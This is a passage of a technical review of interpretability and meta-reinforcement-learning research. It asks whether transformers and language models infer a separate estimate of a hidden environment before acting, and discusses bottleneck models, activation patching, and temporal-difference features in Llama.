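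*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes experiments that overwrite a robot-control model's activations at every time step with those from another episode. Doing the same in a maze could make the agent simply repeat the donor's moves, because the activations would include the donor's changing position. Saving z once and holding it fixed for the whole episode avoids this.

| Outcome | Bearing on separation |
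|---|---|
| The output matches the donor's belief combined with the receiving run's state, for many queries and in unfamiliar environments | Strongly for |
| The same, but only in training environments | For recognising known environments, not for inferring new ones |
| The output repeats the donor's own action whatever the query | Against, at that location: z holds a decision |
| Each patched token changes the move from one place only | Against a central estimate, for answers stored place by place |
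| The output follows the donor only after a swap of all the memory tokens | Undecided, since this moves the whole history |

An output that doesn't change is the hardest result to interpret. In *STAGE* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, inserting activations from a prompt with a different target object moved the action towards the new target in only 37 of 100 cases. The average distance to the new target's action rose slightly, from 1.29 to 1.34. Probes could read the target from the inserted activations, and the paper explicitly declines to conclude that the model ignores them.

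Okcu and colleagues had a similar failure with their language model agent. Replacing a small subspace of its activations never produced the intended action, and adding a direction associated with that action worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. But even replacing the full activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected only 20.8% of choices. If a full swap has so little effect, the failure of a smaller swap at the same location is weak evidence against a separate estimate. A bandit or maze experiment should therefore measure the effect of the full swap first.

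## Models built with a separate environment estimate

Some researchers build models that first estimate the environment and then choose an action, instead of looking for these steps in a trained model. Because they know where the estimate is stored, they can test whether having one improves performance and what a probe or a patch finds when a separate estimate exists.

### A query that receives only a summary

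Mittal and colleagues compared two kinds of transformer with similar numbers of parameters. The standard kind has eight layers, and its query token can attend to every example in the context. In the bottleneck kind, a four-layer transformer turns the examples into a single vector z without access to the query. A second network, either another four-layer transformer or a plain feed-forward network, then makes the prediction from only z and the query.

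The researchers trained both kinds of model from scratch on prediction tasks with known hidden quantities. In linear regression, y = w · x, the hidden quantity is the weight w. Other tasks included sums of sine waves with hidden amplitudes, the pattern puzzles used in IQ tests, and measurements of cells in which experimenters had targeted one or two unnamed genes. The closest task to decision-making came from Alchemy, a reinforcement learning benchmark where potions change the colour, size or shape of stones according to hidden rules. The network receives a record of past changes and predicts how a given potion will affect a given stone.

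The two kinds of model did about equally well on new data resembling the training data, with the standard kind slightly ahead. Mittal and colleagues expected the bottleneck to help on less familiar data. For regression and classification, they drew queries from a distribution three times as wide as in training. For the puzzles, genes and Alchemy, they tested combinations of hidden quantities that did not occur in training, although each part had occurred in other combinations.

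The bottleneck gave no clear advantage in either test. Both kinds of model got much worse at regression, the standard transformer slightly less so, and both performed fairly well on the other tasks. In further linear regressions with 50 to 250 inputs, the standard transformer reliably did better than the model with the bottleneck.

### A good estimate, poorly used

Linear probes accurately recovered the hidden quantities from the bottleneck z in most tasks, although the training loss depended only on the predictions. The main exceptions were regressions generated by a random neural network, whose weights are hard to infer from examples, and classification tasks where the examples left the boundary between classes uncertain.

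The same kind of probe did much worse on the raw examples. The best estimate of w for a single input is Σxy / Σx², which no linear map of the examples can compute, so the network that produced z must have done that calculation rather than the probe.

Mittal and colleagues then changed each step in turn. Adding a loss term that trained z to predict the hidden quantities made almost no difference. Replacing the second network with the true formula, such as w · x in linear regression, greatly improved predictions on unfamiliar data and solved most of the tasks, though the random neural networks were again an exception. They conclude that the prediction step is the weak part, because training produces a good estimate but not a way of using it that works outside the training range.

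The design of the regression test supports this diagnosis. The test examples came from the same distribution as the training examples, and z cannot depend on the query, so the estimate is just as accurate for a distant query as for a near one. An error e in the estimated weight adds (e · x)² to the squared error of the prediction. Tripling the spread of x multiplies this term by nine on average, so any larger increase must come from the second network.

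The experiment with the true formula is a little harder to interpret, because the first network was retrained alongside the formula and may have learned a more accurate z as a result. A stricter version would freeze the original z, decode the hidden quantity from it and put the decoded value into the formula.

If the diagnosis is right, poor generalisation is weak evidence against the two-step account. An agent in Dark Room could infer the goal's location perfectly and still move the wrong way from cells that its training queries never covered.

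Some later work also suggests that using known variables is hard. In *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space*, Schwarcz (2026) studied a partially observed task in which several hidden variables interact to produce the observations. These interactions caused echo state networks (recurrent networks with fixed random connections) to perform suboptimally, and the networks' confidence could fail to match their accuracy. Schwarcz concludes that using the interactions between relevant variables is a separate, non-trivial ability. Echo state networks are very different from transformers, so this result supports Mittal and colleagues' diagnosis only indirectly.

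In Raj and Reddy's *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026), the final feed-forward block applies a summary of the context to the query, as Mittal and colleagues' second network does, but the summary grows layer by layer. In their regression task, a layer can average y_i W x_i over the examples, which gives Wθ plus noise, where θ is the list of hidden weights. Each layer thus measures a few combinations of the weights, and W can depend on the results from earlier layers.

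Whether choosing measurements layer by layer helps depends on the prior. With a Gaussian prior, earlier results don't affect which measurement is most useful next, so one wide layer does as well as several narrow ones. Raj and Reddy also constructed a prior in which the weights form a tree and only those on one path from the root to a leaf matter. A tree with four levels has 15 weights, but a network that measures one weight per layer can follow the path in four layers. Trained transformers matched the theory's predictions, and patching showed that summaries in intermediate layers control what later layers collect.

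This complicates the swaps proposed for bandits and mazes, because patching an early estimate could change which evidence later layers take from the receiving history. The final estimate might then match neither run.

### Swapping one rule in Alchemy

Mittal and colleagues also intervened on both kinds of transformer in the Alchemy task. Each Alchemy environment has three hidden parts: a graph of possible changes, a map that relates the visible potions to the graph, and a map that relates the visible stones to it. There are 109 graphs, 48 potion maps and 32 stone maps, which makes 167,424 environments.

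They used distributed alignment search to look for a ten-dimensional subspace that carried one of the three parts. They then took two environments that differed only in that part, copied the subspace from one run to the other, and checked the predictions for every query. Many answers are the same in both environments, so they corrected the score for this:

(accuracy after the swap − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

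If 60% of the answers would be right without a swap and 90% are right with it, for example, the score is 0.75.

The swaps worked in the bottleneck model but not in the standard transformer. The bottleneck result is informative because one hidden part could be changed while the other two stayed the same. Replacing all of z would have worked by design, because the second network has no other information about the context.

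The failure in the standard transformer has at least two possible explanations. The network may map its input directly to an action without estimating the environment. Mittal and colleagues mention another possibility, that the network spreads its estimate over many tokens and layers. A small subspace at one location would then miss most of the estimate.

### Planning in an inferred graph

Jiang, Ke and van Hasselt (2023), in *Learning How to Infer Partial MDPs for In-Context Adaptation and Exploration*, built an agent for a simplified version of Alchemy with one stone and six potions. The stone's colour, size and shape can each take two values, so its eight possible forms can be drawn as the corners of a cube. Each of the cube's 12 edges represents a change that may or may not be possible in the current environment. This model is partial because it leaves out that potions run out.

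Jiang and colleagues trained a transformer to estimate the probability of each edge from the agent's history, using histories of random actions labelled with the true edges. At each step, the agent draws a graph from these probabilities, uses value iteration (a standard planning algorithm) to find the best route to the most valuable stone, takes one action and updates its history. On ten graphs that were not used in training, the agent reached about 90% of the best possible reward within 100 steps.

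The action step is an exact algorithm, much like the true formula in Mittal and colleagues' experiment. The agent's success on new graphs fits Mittal and colleagues' diagnosis. However, Jiang and colleagues did not compare the agent with a transformer trained to choose actions directly from the same histories, so their results don't show how much separating the environment estimate from the action step contributed.

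The ablation changed only the action step. The agent planned directly with the edge probabilities, treating each edge as a move that sometimes fails, instead of sampling a graph from them. It earned slightly more reward early on but tried fewer different moves, and its estimates of the edges improved more slowly and ended up less accurate. Both versions used the same trained transformer, so the difference in estimates came from the histories the two planners produced. Keeping the environment estimate separate from the action step makes this kind of experiment easy, because a researcher can replace one without retraining the other.

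However, the transformer treats the edges as independent, so its estimate is not a full posterior. It allows 4,096 graphs when only 109 can occur. Suppose the history leaves two graphs equally likely, one with edge 1 and the other with edge 2, but otherwise identical. Each of these edges then has a probability of 1/2, and half of the graphs drawn from the estimate will contain both edges or neither.

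The separation is also slightly incomplete, because the same transformer identifies the stone's corner for the planner and reads the whole history to do so. It should learn to use only the current state for this, but the architecture doesn't force it to.

### A posterior that the explorer never reads

Pure exploration means identifying something, such as the best arm of a bandit, with as few queries as possible, regardless of the reward collected along the way. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) trains two transformers for this task. The inference network outputs a probability for each possible answer, and the exploration network chooses the next query or stops.

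The posterior enters the exploration network's training through the reward. In the version that stops when it is confident enough, each query costs 1, and stopping earns

λ · max_H I(H | D),

where I(H | D) is the inference network's probability for answer H after history D, and λ sets the value of being right. The exploration network learns to make queries that will leave the inference network confident. After training, it chooses its queries from the raw history alone.

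The most informative ablation suggests that a good posterior isn't enough for good exploration. It kept the inference network but replaced the explorer with a simple rule that pulls the arm most likely to be the best and stops when that probability passes a threshold. The rule needed fairly few pulls on average, but some runs took far longer, and its accuracy fell below the 90% target when there were many arms.

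In another of their bandit tasks, one arm is never the best, but its average reward encodes which arm is. The trained explorer used this arm, which a rule that always pulls the arm most likely to be best would not do, and found the best arm in close to the theoretical minimum number of pulls. In a guessing game with 256 options, where each guess reveals whether the target is higher or lower, the explorer learned binary search. It took at most eight guesses (log₂ 256) in each of 100 test games.

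This system contains an accurate posterior that has no direct effect on its queries. Editing the inference network's output at test time would change the final answer but none of the queries.

### A belief with a way around it

*Heuristic Transformer* (Dippel, Lisitsa and Peng, 2025) adds an explicit belief to a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few random variables, first learns to summarise past transitions so that it can predict their rewards from the summary. In Dark Room the summary has ten dimensions. The policy transformer then receives the query state, this summary and all the raw transitions, and learns to predict the optimal action. Dippel, Peng and Lisitsa (2026) published a shorter conference version under the same title.

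The design outperformed an ordinary DPT in Dark Room, and the gap was larger in a 40 × 40 version, where about 88% of the training histories contained no reward. In the main ablation, Dippel and colleagues removed the autoencoder and trained the policy transformer to predict rewards as a second output. This version did worse in Dark Room, so learning the belief separately seems to help more than training one network on both objectives.

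But the policy still has the whole history. It could use the belief for every decision, use it only when the history contains no reward, or ignore it and search the transitions directly. The better scores suggest that the belief has some effect, but they don't show that it works as an estimate of the environment. The model also scored higher than a DPT on four simulated robots with fixed rewards and dynamics, where there was no hidden environment to infer (3,565 against 3,099 on a walking task, for example). Swapping in the belief from a history with a different goal would be more informative.

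*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) describes CRAFT, a robot manipulation system whose policy receives only the current state and a belief over five latent variables. A transformer infers the belief from past states and rewards, and the policy's training signal cannot alter that transformer. In an ablation, the transformer was trained to predict the next state as well as the reward. Average return fell from 3,167 to 2,738 on the ten training tasks and from 917 to 685 on five new ones. Added prediction objectives had made recurrent agents' bottlenecks more Bayesian, but here the extra target made the belief less useful. On the new tasks, CRAFT did no better than the strongest earlier method, which scored 946.

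### Known cases for probes and patches

These designs differ in how much the history can affect an action without passing through the estimate.

| Model | Input to the step that predicts or acts | Route around the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues' bottleneck | Query and summary | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Inferred graph and the stone's corner | Small, through the inferred corner |
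| Soufi Enavati and colleagues | Current state and belief | None |
| Dippel and colleagues | Query, belief and raw history | Open |
| Russo and colleagues' explorer | Raw history | Complete, since the explorer doesn't read the posterior |

Models built with a separate environment estimate provide no evidence about whether ordinary transformers form one. Mittal and colleagues' models with and without a separate estimate also performed so similarly that a researcher could not tell from a score which kind they were testing. These models are more useful for checking how reliable the tests for such an estimate are.

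The bottleneck transformer can serve as a positive control if the search for the environment estimate doesn't start at the bottleneck. Mittal and colleagues knew where to look in that model but not in the standard transformer, so their two results are hard to compare. A fairer test would run the same search over every layer and token of both models. If that search missed the estimate in the bottleneck model, failing to find one in the standard transformer would be very weak evidence that none exists there.

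As a second control, a researcher could train a model that spreads the estimate across eight small summary vectors instead of one. The vectors would sit at different tokens, each computed from the whole history, and the query would read all eight. If swapping a single vector had no effect but swapping all eight redirected the predictions, the same pattern in an ordinary transformer would be compatible with a separate estimate.

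Russo and colleagues' system is a negative control. Probes on its inference network should recover the posterior easily, but patching that network cannot change a query, so any finding that the posterior directly controls the queries would be a false positive.

Jiang and colleagues' planner can compute the exact actions that a patch should produce. If a researcher changes one edge in the inferred graph, value iteration gives the correct new action from every corner of the cube. The researcher could then look for where the transformer's earlier layers represent that edge, patch it there, and check that the probabilities for the other 11 edges stay the same.

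Dippel and colleagues' design could produce intermediate cases, because hiding the raw history from the policy in 0%, 50% or 100% of training examples should make it depend on the belief to different degrees. At 100%, the policy has only the belief to act on, so swapping in a different belief should redirect the agent completely. The results at 0% and 50% would show how large an effect to expect when a network has an estimate but can also act without it.

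## Language models choosing actions from a prompt

Language models are trained to predict text, and their developers don't build in a component for estimating the environment. But some models can solve small decision problems when the prompt describes a game and lists what has happened so far. They may do this differently from the small transformers that researchers train on bandits and mazes.

The most detailed evidence on these models favours a rival to the two-step account. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) found internal signals in Llama 3 70B resembling those of a learner that caches action values. Fang and Rajan, by contrast, found no value gradients that could explain their maze network's choices.

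### A game of two choices

The simplest of Demircan and colleagues' tasks is a text game. Each episode begins with a choice between left and right, which earns nothing and leads to a state labelled "apple" or "orange". A second choice between left and right earns points and ends the episode. The game is deterministic, but the prompt doesn't state its rules, so the transitions and points are the hidden environment. The history is a list of plain sentences about what the player picked, saw and earned.

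One way to learn such a game is Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning. For each action in each state, the learner keeps a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward after that action, discounted by a factor γ per step. After moving from state s to state s′ with action a and reward r, it computes the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and updates the Q-value by

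Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ,

where α is the learning rate.

Demircan and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1 for this game. Suppose "left" at the start has a Q-value of 2, and the better action in the apple state has a Q-value of 6. The player picks left, earns nothing and sees an apple. The error is 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 2 = 3.94, so the Q-value of "left" rises from 2 to 2.394 because the move led to a valuable state. The learner stores only this new value, not the fact that "left" leads to the apple.

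Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes. It earned clearly more than chance and often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. The researchers then fitted several simple learners to Llama's choices and scored how badly each predicted them. Q-learning scored 2,729, a learner that considers only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a rule that repeats frequent past actions scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing. Q-learning also predicted the choices better than a look-up rule that favours the action Llama took in the same state during its best episode so far.

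### Features that follow the learning error

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find related signals inside Llama. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a list of features, while a penalty keeps most features at zero on any given input. These features are often easier to interpret than individual neurons.

The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and task. They looked for features whose activity rose and fell with the Q-values or errors of a Q-learner given the same history. They then set the best-matching features to zero and measured the effect.

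Llama chose actions only in the text game. In the second task, it was given the record of a Q-learning agent navigating a 5 × 5 grid and predicted the agent's next action. The agent gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for every other move. In the third task, which had no actions or rewards, Llama was given the nodes visited on a random walk through a graph with three tightly connected groups of five nodes, and predicted the next node.

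| Task | Llama's output | Feature's correlation with the error | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice game | Its own actions | 0.58 | Less reward, and choices less like Q-learning |
| 5 × 5 grid | Another agent's actions | At least 0.75 for each of four features | Worse predictions |
| Graph | The next node | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% (the best possible is 25%) |

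In the game and the grid, removing the features least correlated with the error had little or no effect. The researchers describe no such control for the graph. In the game, multiplying the error feature by −10 weakened the match between later layers and both the Q-values and the errors, as expected if later layers use the error to update the values. The researchers repeated most of the analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which played the game worse than Llama but had features with similar correlations.

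A correlation of 0.58 means that the feature and the Q-learner's error share about a third of their variation. The feature was chosen as the best match among many candidates in 80 layers, which may have inflated the correlation somewhat. The least correlated feature, used as the control, may hardly affect any choice. A fairer control would be a feature that is equally active and influences the output as much, but is unrelated to the error.

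The interventions also lower Llama's score without showing a specific change in what it learned. If the feature is a learning error, raising it after a move to the left should make Llama more likely to go left in later episodes, and lowering it should make Llama less likely to do so. The score would also drop if the interventions removed some other signal that Llama needs to make sense of rewards, such as one it uses to infer the environment.

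### One attention layer can perform the update

A transformer can carry out temporal-difference learning with a single attention layer. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) constructed such a layer to perform SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. SARSA calculates the temporal-difference error using the value of the next action the agent took, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best next action.

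In their version, a Q-value is the product w · φ(s, a), where φ is a list of known features and w is a list of weights to learn. Each token i describes one move. It holds the features φ_i of the current state and action, the discounted features γφ_i⁺ of the next state and action, and the reward r_i. The last token holds w. With the right query and key weights, the attention score between token i and the last token is

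r_i + γ w · φ_i⁺ − w · φ_i = δ_i,

which is the temporal-difference error for that move. If the value vector is αφ_i, the layer's output at the last token is

w + (α/n) Σ_i δ_i φ_i,

where n is the number of moves. This is one SARSA update over the whole history. Liang and Lai also constructed a layer for actor-critic learning, which updates a policy along with its value estimates. In both cases, the agent uses the updated weights to choose its next actions, so the layer helps to improve a policy and doesn't merely evaluate a fixed one.

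This proves only that the mechanism is possible. The construction uses linear attention instead of the softmax attention in ordinary language models, and it requires a very specific input format. In experiments, training recovered the constructed weights, but the loss directly rewarded the network for copying the SARSA update. The proof that training converges applies only to networks that start close to the solution. In another experiment, a softmax version with one attention head did not match the SARSA teacher. None of this shows that training on text would lead a model like Llama to the same algorithm.

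### Cached values or a model of the environment

If Llama does what Demircan and colleagues propose, it can choose actions without estimating the environment. Each error changes a stored value, and the model picks the action with the highest value in the current state. Those values depend on both the transitions and the rewards, but the model doesn't have to represent either one separately. Their results therefore support cached action values over the two-step account, at least as an explanation of how Llama plays the game.

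But the game and the grid can hardly distinguish Q-learning from planning. The researchers compared Q-learning only with simpler rules, not with a planner that learns the transitions and rewards and then works out the best action. In a game without randomness, a planner and a Q-learner eventually make the same choices. Both would also do better than a learner that considers only immediate rewards, because the first choice never earns any.

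The experiments on people that inspired this game avoid the problem by making the transitions random. Suppose "left" usually leads to the apple and "right" to the orange, but the player picks left, lands on the orange by chance and earns a large reward there. A simple value learner would become more likely to pick left again, because that choice came before the reward. A planner would become more likely to pick right, which leads to the orange more reliably.

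In the grid, the Q-values contain much of the information in an estimate of the goal's location. Once the agent has learned the grid, its best action has a Q-value of 1 when the goal is one step away, −0.01 at two steps and −1.01 at three. The prompt gives the agent's coordinates at every step, so a language model that inferred the goal's coordinates and computed the distance to them could have features that follow the Q-values closely without doing any Q-learning.

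In their hardest test, Demircan and colleagues enlarged the grid to 7 × 7 and started the agent in a random cell each episode. The look-up rule then predicted the agent's actions no better than chance, but Llama still predicted them well. The researchers take this as further evidence for temporal-difference learning. The result counts against copying from the best episode, but a model that heads for an inferred goal would also cope with new starting cells.

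Predicting a Q-learner's actions is also a different task from choosing one's own. As with algorithm distillation, a good predictor has to track whatever the source algorithm uses, which here is a set of Q-values. Llama predicted the actions better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones, so it used the rewards. But the value-like features in the grid may be part of its model of the Q-learner, and it might not use them to choose its own actions.

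The distinction between caching and planning also depends on how much a learner replays its past. The Q-learner in these comparisons averages its error over the last four moves in the game and over the entire history in the other tasks. A learner that replays its whole history until the values stop changing arrives at the same Q-values as a planner that builds a model from the same moves. A transformer has its whole history available at every step, so it could easily fall between caching and planning.

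A change in the history could distinguish a planner from a learner with little replay. Suppose Llama has learned that "left" leads to the apple, where it can earn 9 points, and "right" leads to the orange, where it can earn 6. The prompt then adds several episodes that begin in the apple state, where every choice earns nothing. In the next full episode, a planner would go right, but a learner that replays only its last four moves would probably still go left, because none of the new episodes included the first choice. The researchers ran versions of the game in which the rewards or transitions changed halfway, but they used these to train the autoencoders and examine the features, not to compare Llama's choices with a planner's.

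The graph task fits the two-step account better than the other two tasks do. There, the researchers compared Llama's features with the successor representation,

M(s, s′) = the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after starting in s.

Temporal-difference learning can build this table from the same kind of error as before, computed from visits instead of rewards. Llama's features correlated more strongly with the table (0.62) than with the plain transition probabilities (0.49). The gap was wider for the learning signals, where the features had a correlation of 0.60 with the successor representation's error and 0.18 with a measure of how surprising each transition was. The researchers conclude that Llama learns the graph through temporal differences.

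This doesn't rule out a model of the transitions. If T is the table of transition probabilities, then

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. A network could estimate T by counting and then look several steps ahead to get M. The successor representation is itself a partial description of the environment, because multiplying it by a list of rewards gives the value of every state under the same policy. If the rewards changed, the network could keep M and compute new values. A network that stored M would therefore have inferred part of the hidden environment in a reusable form, whatever algorithm produced it. Llama's activations also revealed which nodes connect two groups, a fact that is useful for planning but unnecessary for predicting the next node. However, the task involved no decisions, so it can't show whether Llama would use this information to choose an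 action.

### Beliefs and actions in a fully visible grid

A model with a correct belief can still choose a bad action. Okcu and colleagues measured how well beliefs and actions matched in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on their grid with a key and a locked door. Each prompt showed the whole 9 × 9 grid and whether the agent held the key, but none of its earlier moves. The study therefore tests how a belief about the current state leads to an action, not how a model infers a hidden environment from its history.

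The researchers estimated two things. Probes on the model's activations gave a belief q(s), a probability for each of the 142 possible states. A second model, fitted to the agent's own choices, gave a value g(s) for each state. If T(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, the belief–action gap of the chosen action a is

R = max_a′ E_{s∼q}[g(T(s, a′))] − E_{s∼q}[g(T(s, a))],

where E_{s∼q} is the average over states drawn from the belief. The gap is the value lost by not taking the best action under the decoded belief. In an example that the researchers constructed, moving up has an average value of 3.95 and moving right has 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. An agent with a false belief can still have a gap of zero if it acts sensibly on that belief.

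The researchers compared actions the model gave immediately with actions it gave after writing out its reasoning. Over 3,194 decisions, the actions became more consistent with the decoded belief after reasoning, and the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. However, the belief became more diffuse, with its entropy rising from 1.494 to 2.085. On states absent from the probes' training data, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

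The more diffuse belief doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost the agent's position. The researchers read the earlier belief from the last three tokens of the prompt and the later one from the last three tokens of the reasoning. By then, the model may already have chosen a move and no longer need the position at those tokens. It can also look up the position again in the grid, which remains in the prompt.

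The fall in the gap is hard to interpret too. The researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning, and these predicted 29.2% and 45.2% of the model's choices in held-out states, where uniform guessing would get 25%. Each gap is therefore measured using values fitted to the same kind of choices it is used to assess. If choices made after reasoning are easier to fit, the gap could shrink without any change in how the model uses its beliefs. The gap still fell when the researchers changed how sharply the fitted policy favours higher values, but that doesn't remove this problem.

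Other results from the study give more direct evidence that the model's choice of action can change without a change in its beliefs. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose an action. Its preferred action typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. They also asked the model six questions about the current state, such as whether there was a wall to the left. In 682 cases where the preferred action changed, the correctness of any of the six answers changed only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal action to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. The model gave these answers in separate runs, so it may have retrieved facts that it didn't use in the decision. Still, correcting a mistaken belief evidently wasn't the usual reason for changing the action.

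Changing the reasoning text strongly affected which action the model favored. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that ended in a different action. The model gave the second decision's action an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they included, and gave the first decision's action only 0.13 to 0.17.

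Adding a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move could have a similar effect. It always changed the model's choice when the model gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and still did so in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. Editing the model's activations gave only limited control.

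Changing the text is a stronger intervention than editing the activations. New text changes the input to every layer, and the model recomputes everything that follows from it. The activation edits changed at most 12 tokens and left the rest of the original reasoning available to later layers. The contrast therefore doesn't show that the activations lack the information behind the choice, since the text can affect the action only through activations.

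The text transplants also don't show whether the model adopted a belief or a decision. The transplanted reasoning can include a description of the other grid position, a plan and a preferred move, and the added sentence names an action outright. A better test of belief would insert a false statement about the state without mentioning a move. For example, if the text falsely said that the agent was directly below the key, an agent acting on that belief should move up.

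### Belief states from long prompts

Language models can also form beliefs about states that the prompt doesn't show. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by random processes with a few hidden states. The team designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. To predict the next letter as well as possible, a model has to learn the rules of the process and then track which hidden state the process is in.

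At the best layer, linear probes recovered the exact Bayesian belief about the hidden state with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted this belief better than the next-letter probabilities did, so the models kept more information than predicting the next letter required. Some of the high scores had a less interesting cause, though, since for most families the researchers could also decode the corresponding beliefs surprisingly well when they gave the models sequences with only short-range patterns.

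Balcells and colleagues then inserted a different belief into the activations at the last ten letters. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, most reliably when the edit was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not produce the target predictions. As with Ehrlich and colleagues' belief patching, though, the edit may have worked partly by inserting an already computed prediction. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief affects predictions further ahead.

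In these experiments, the rules of the process correspond to the hidden environment θ, while the hidden state keeps changing. The researchers decoded only the state, and did so after about 15,000 letters, when the models' predictions had stopped improving. A model could hardly track the state so well without learning something about the rules, and probes for one process tended to work worse on dissimilar processes. The experiments are good evidence that language models can infer hidden quantities from a long prompt, but only indirect evidence of how they represent the environment. The models also had no actions to choose.
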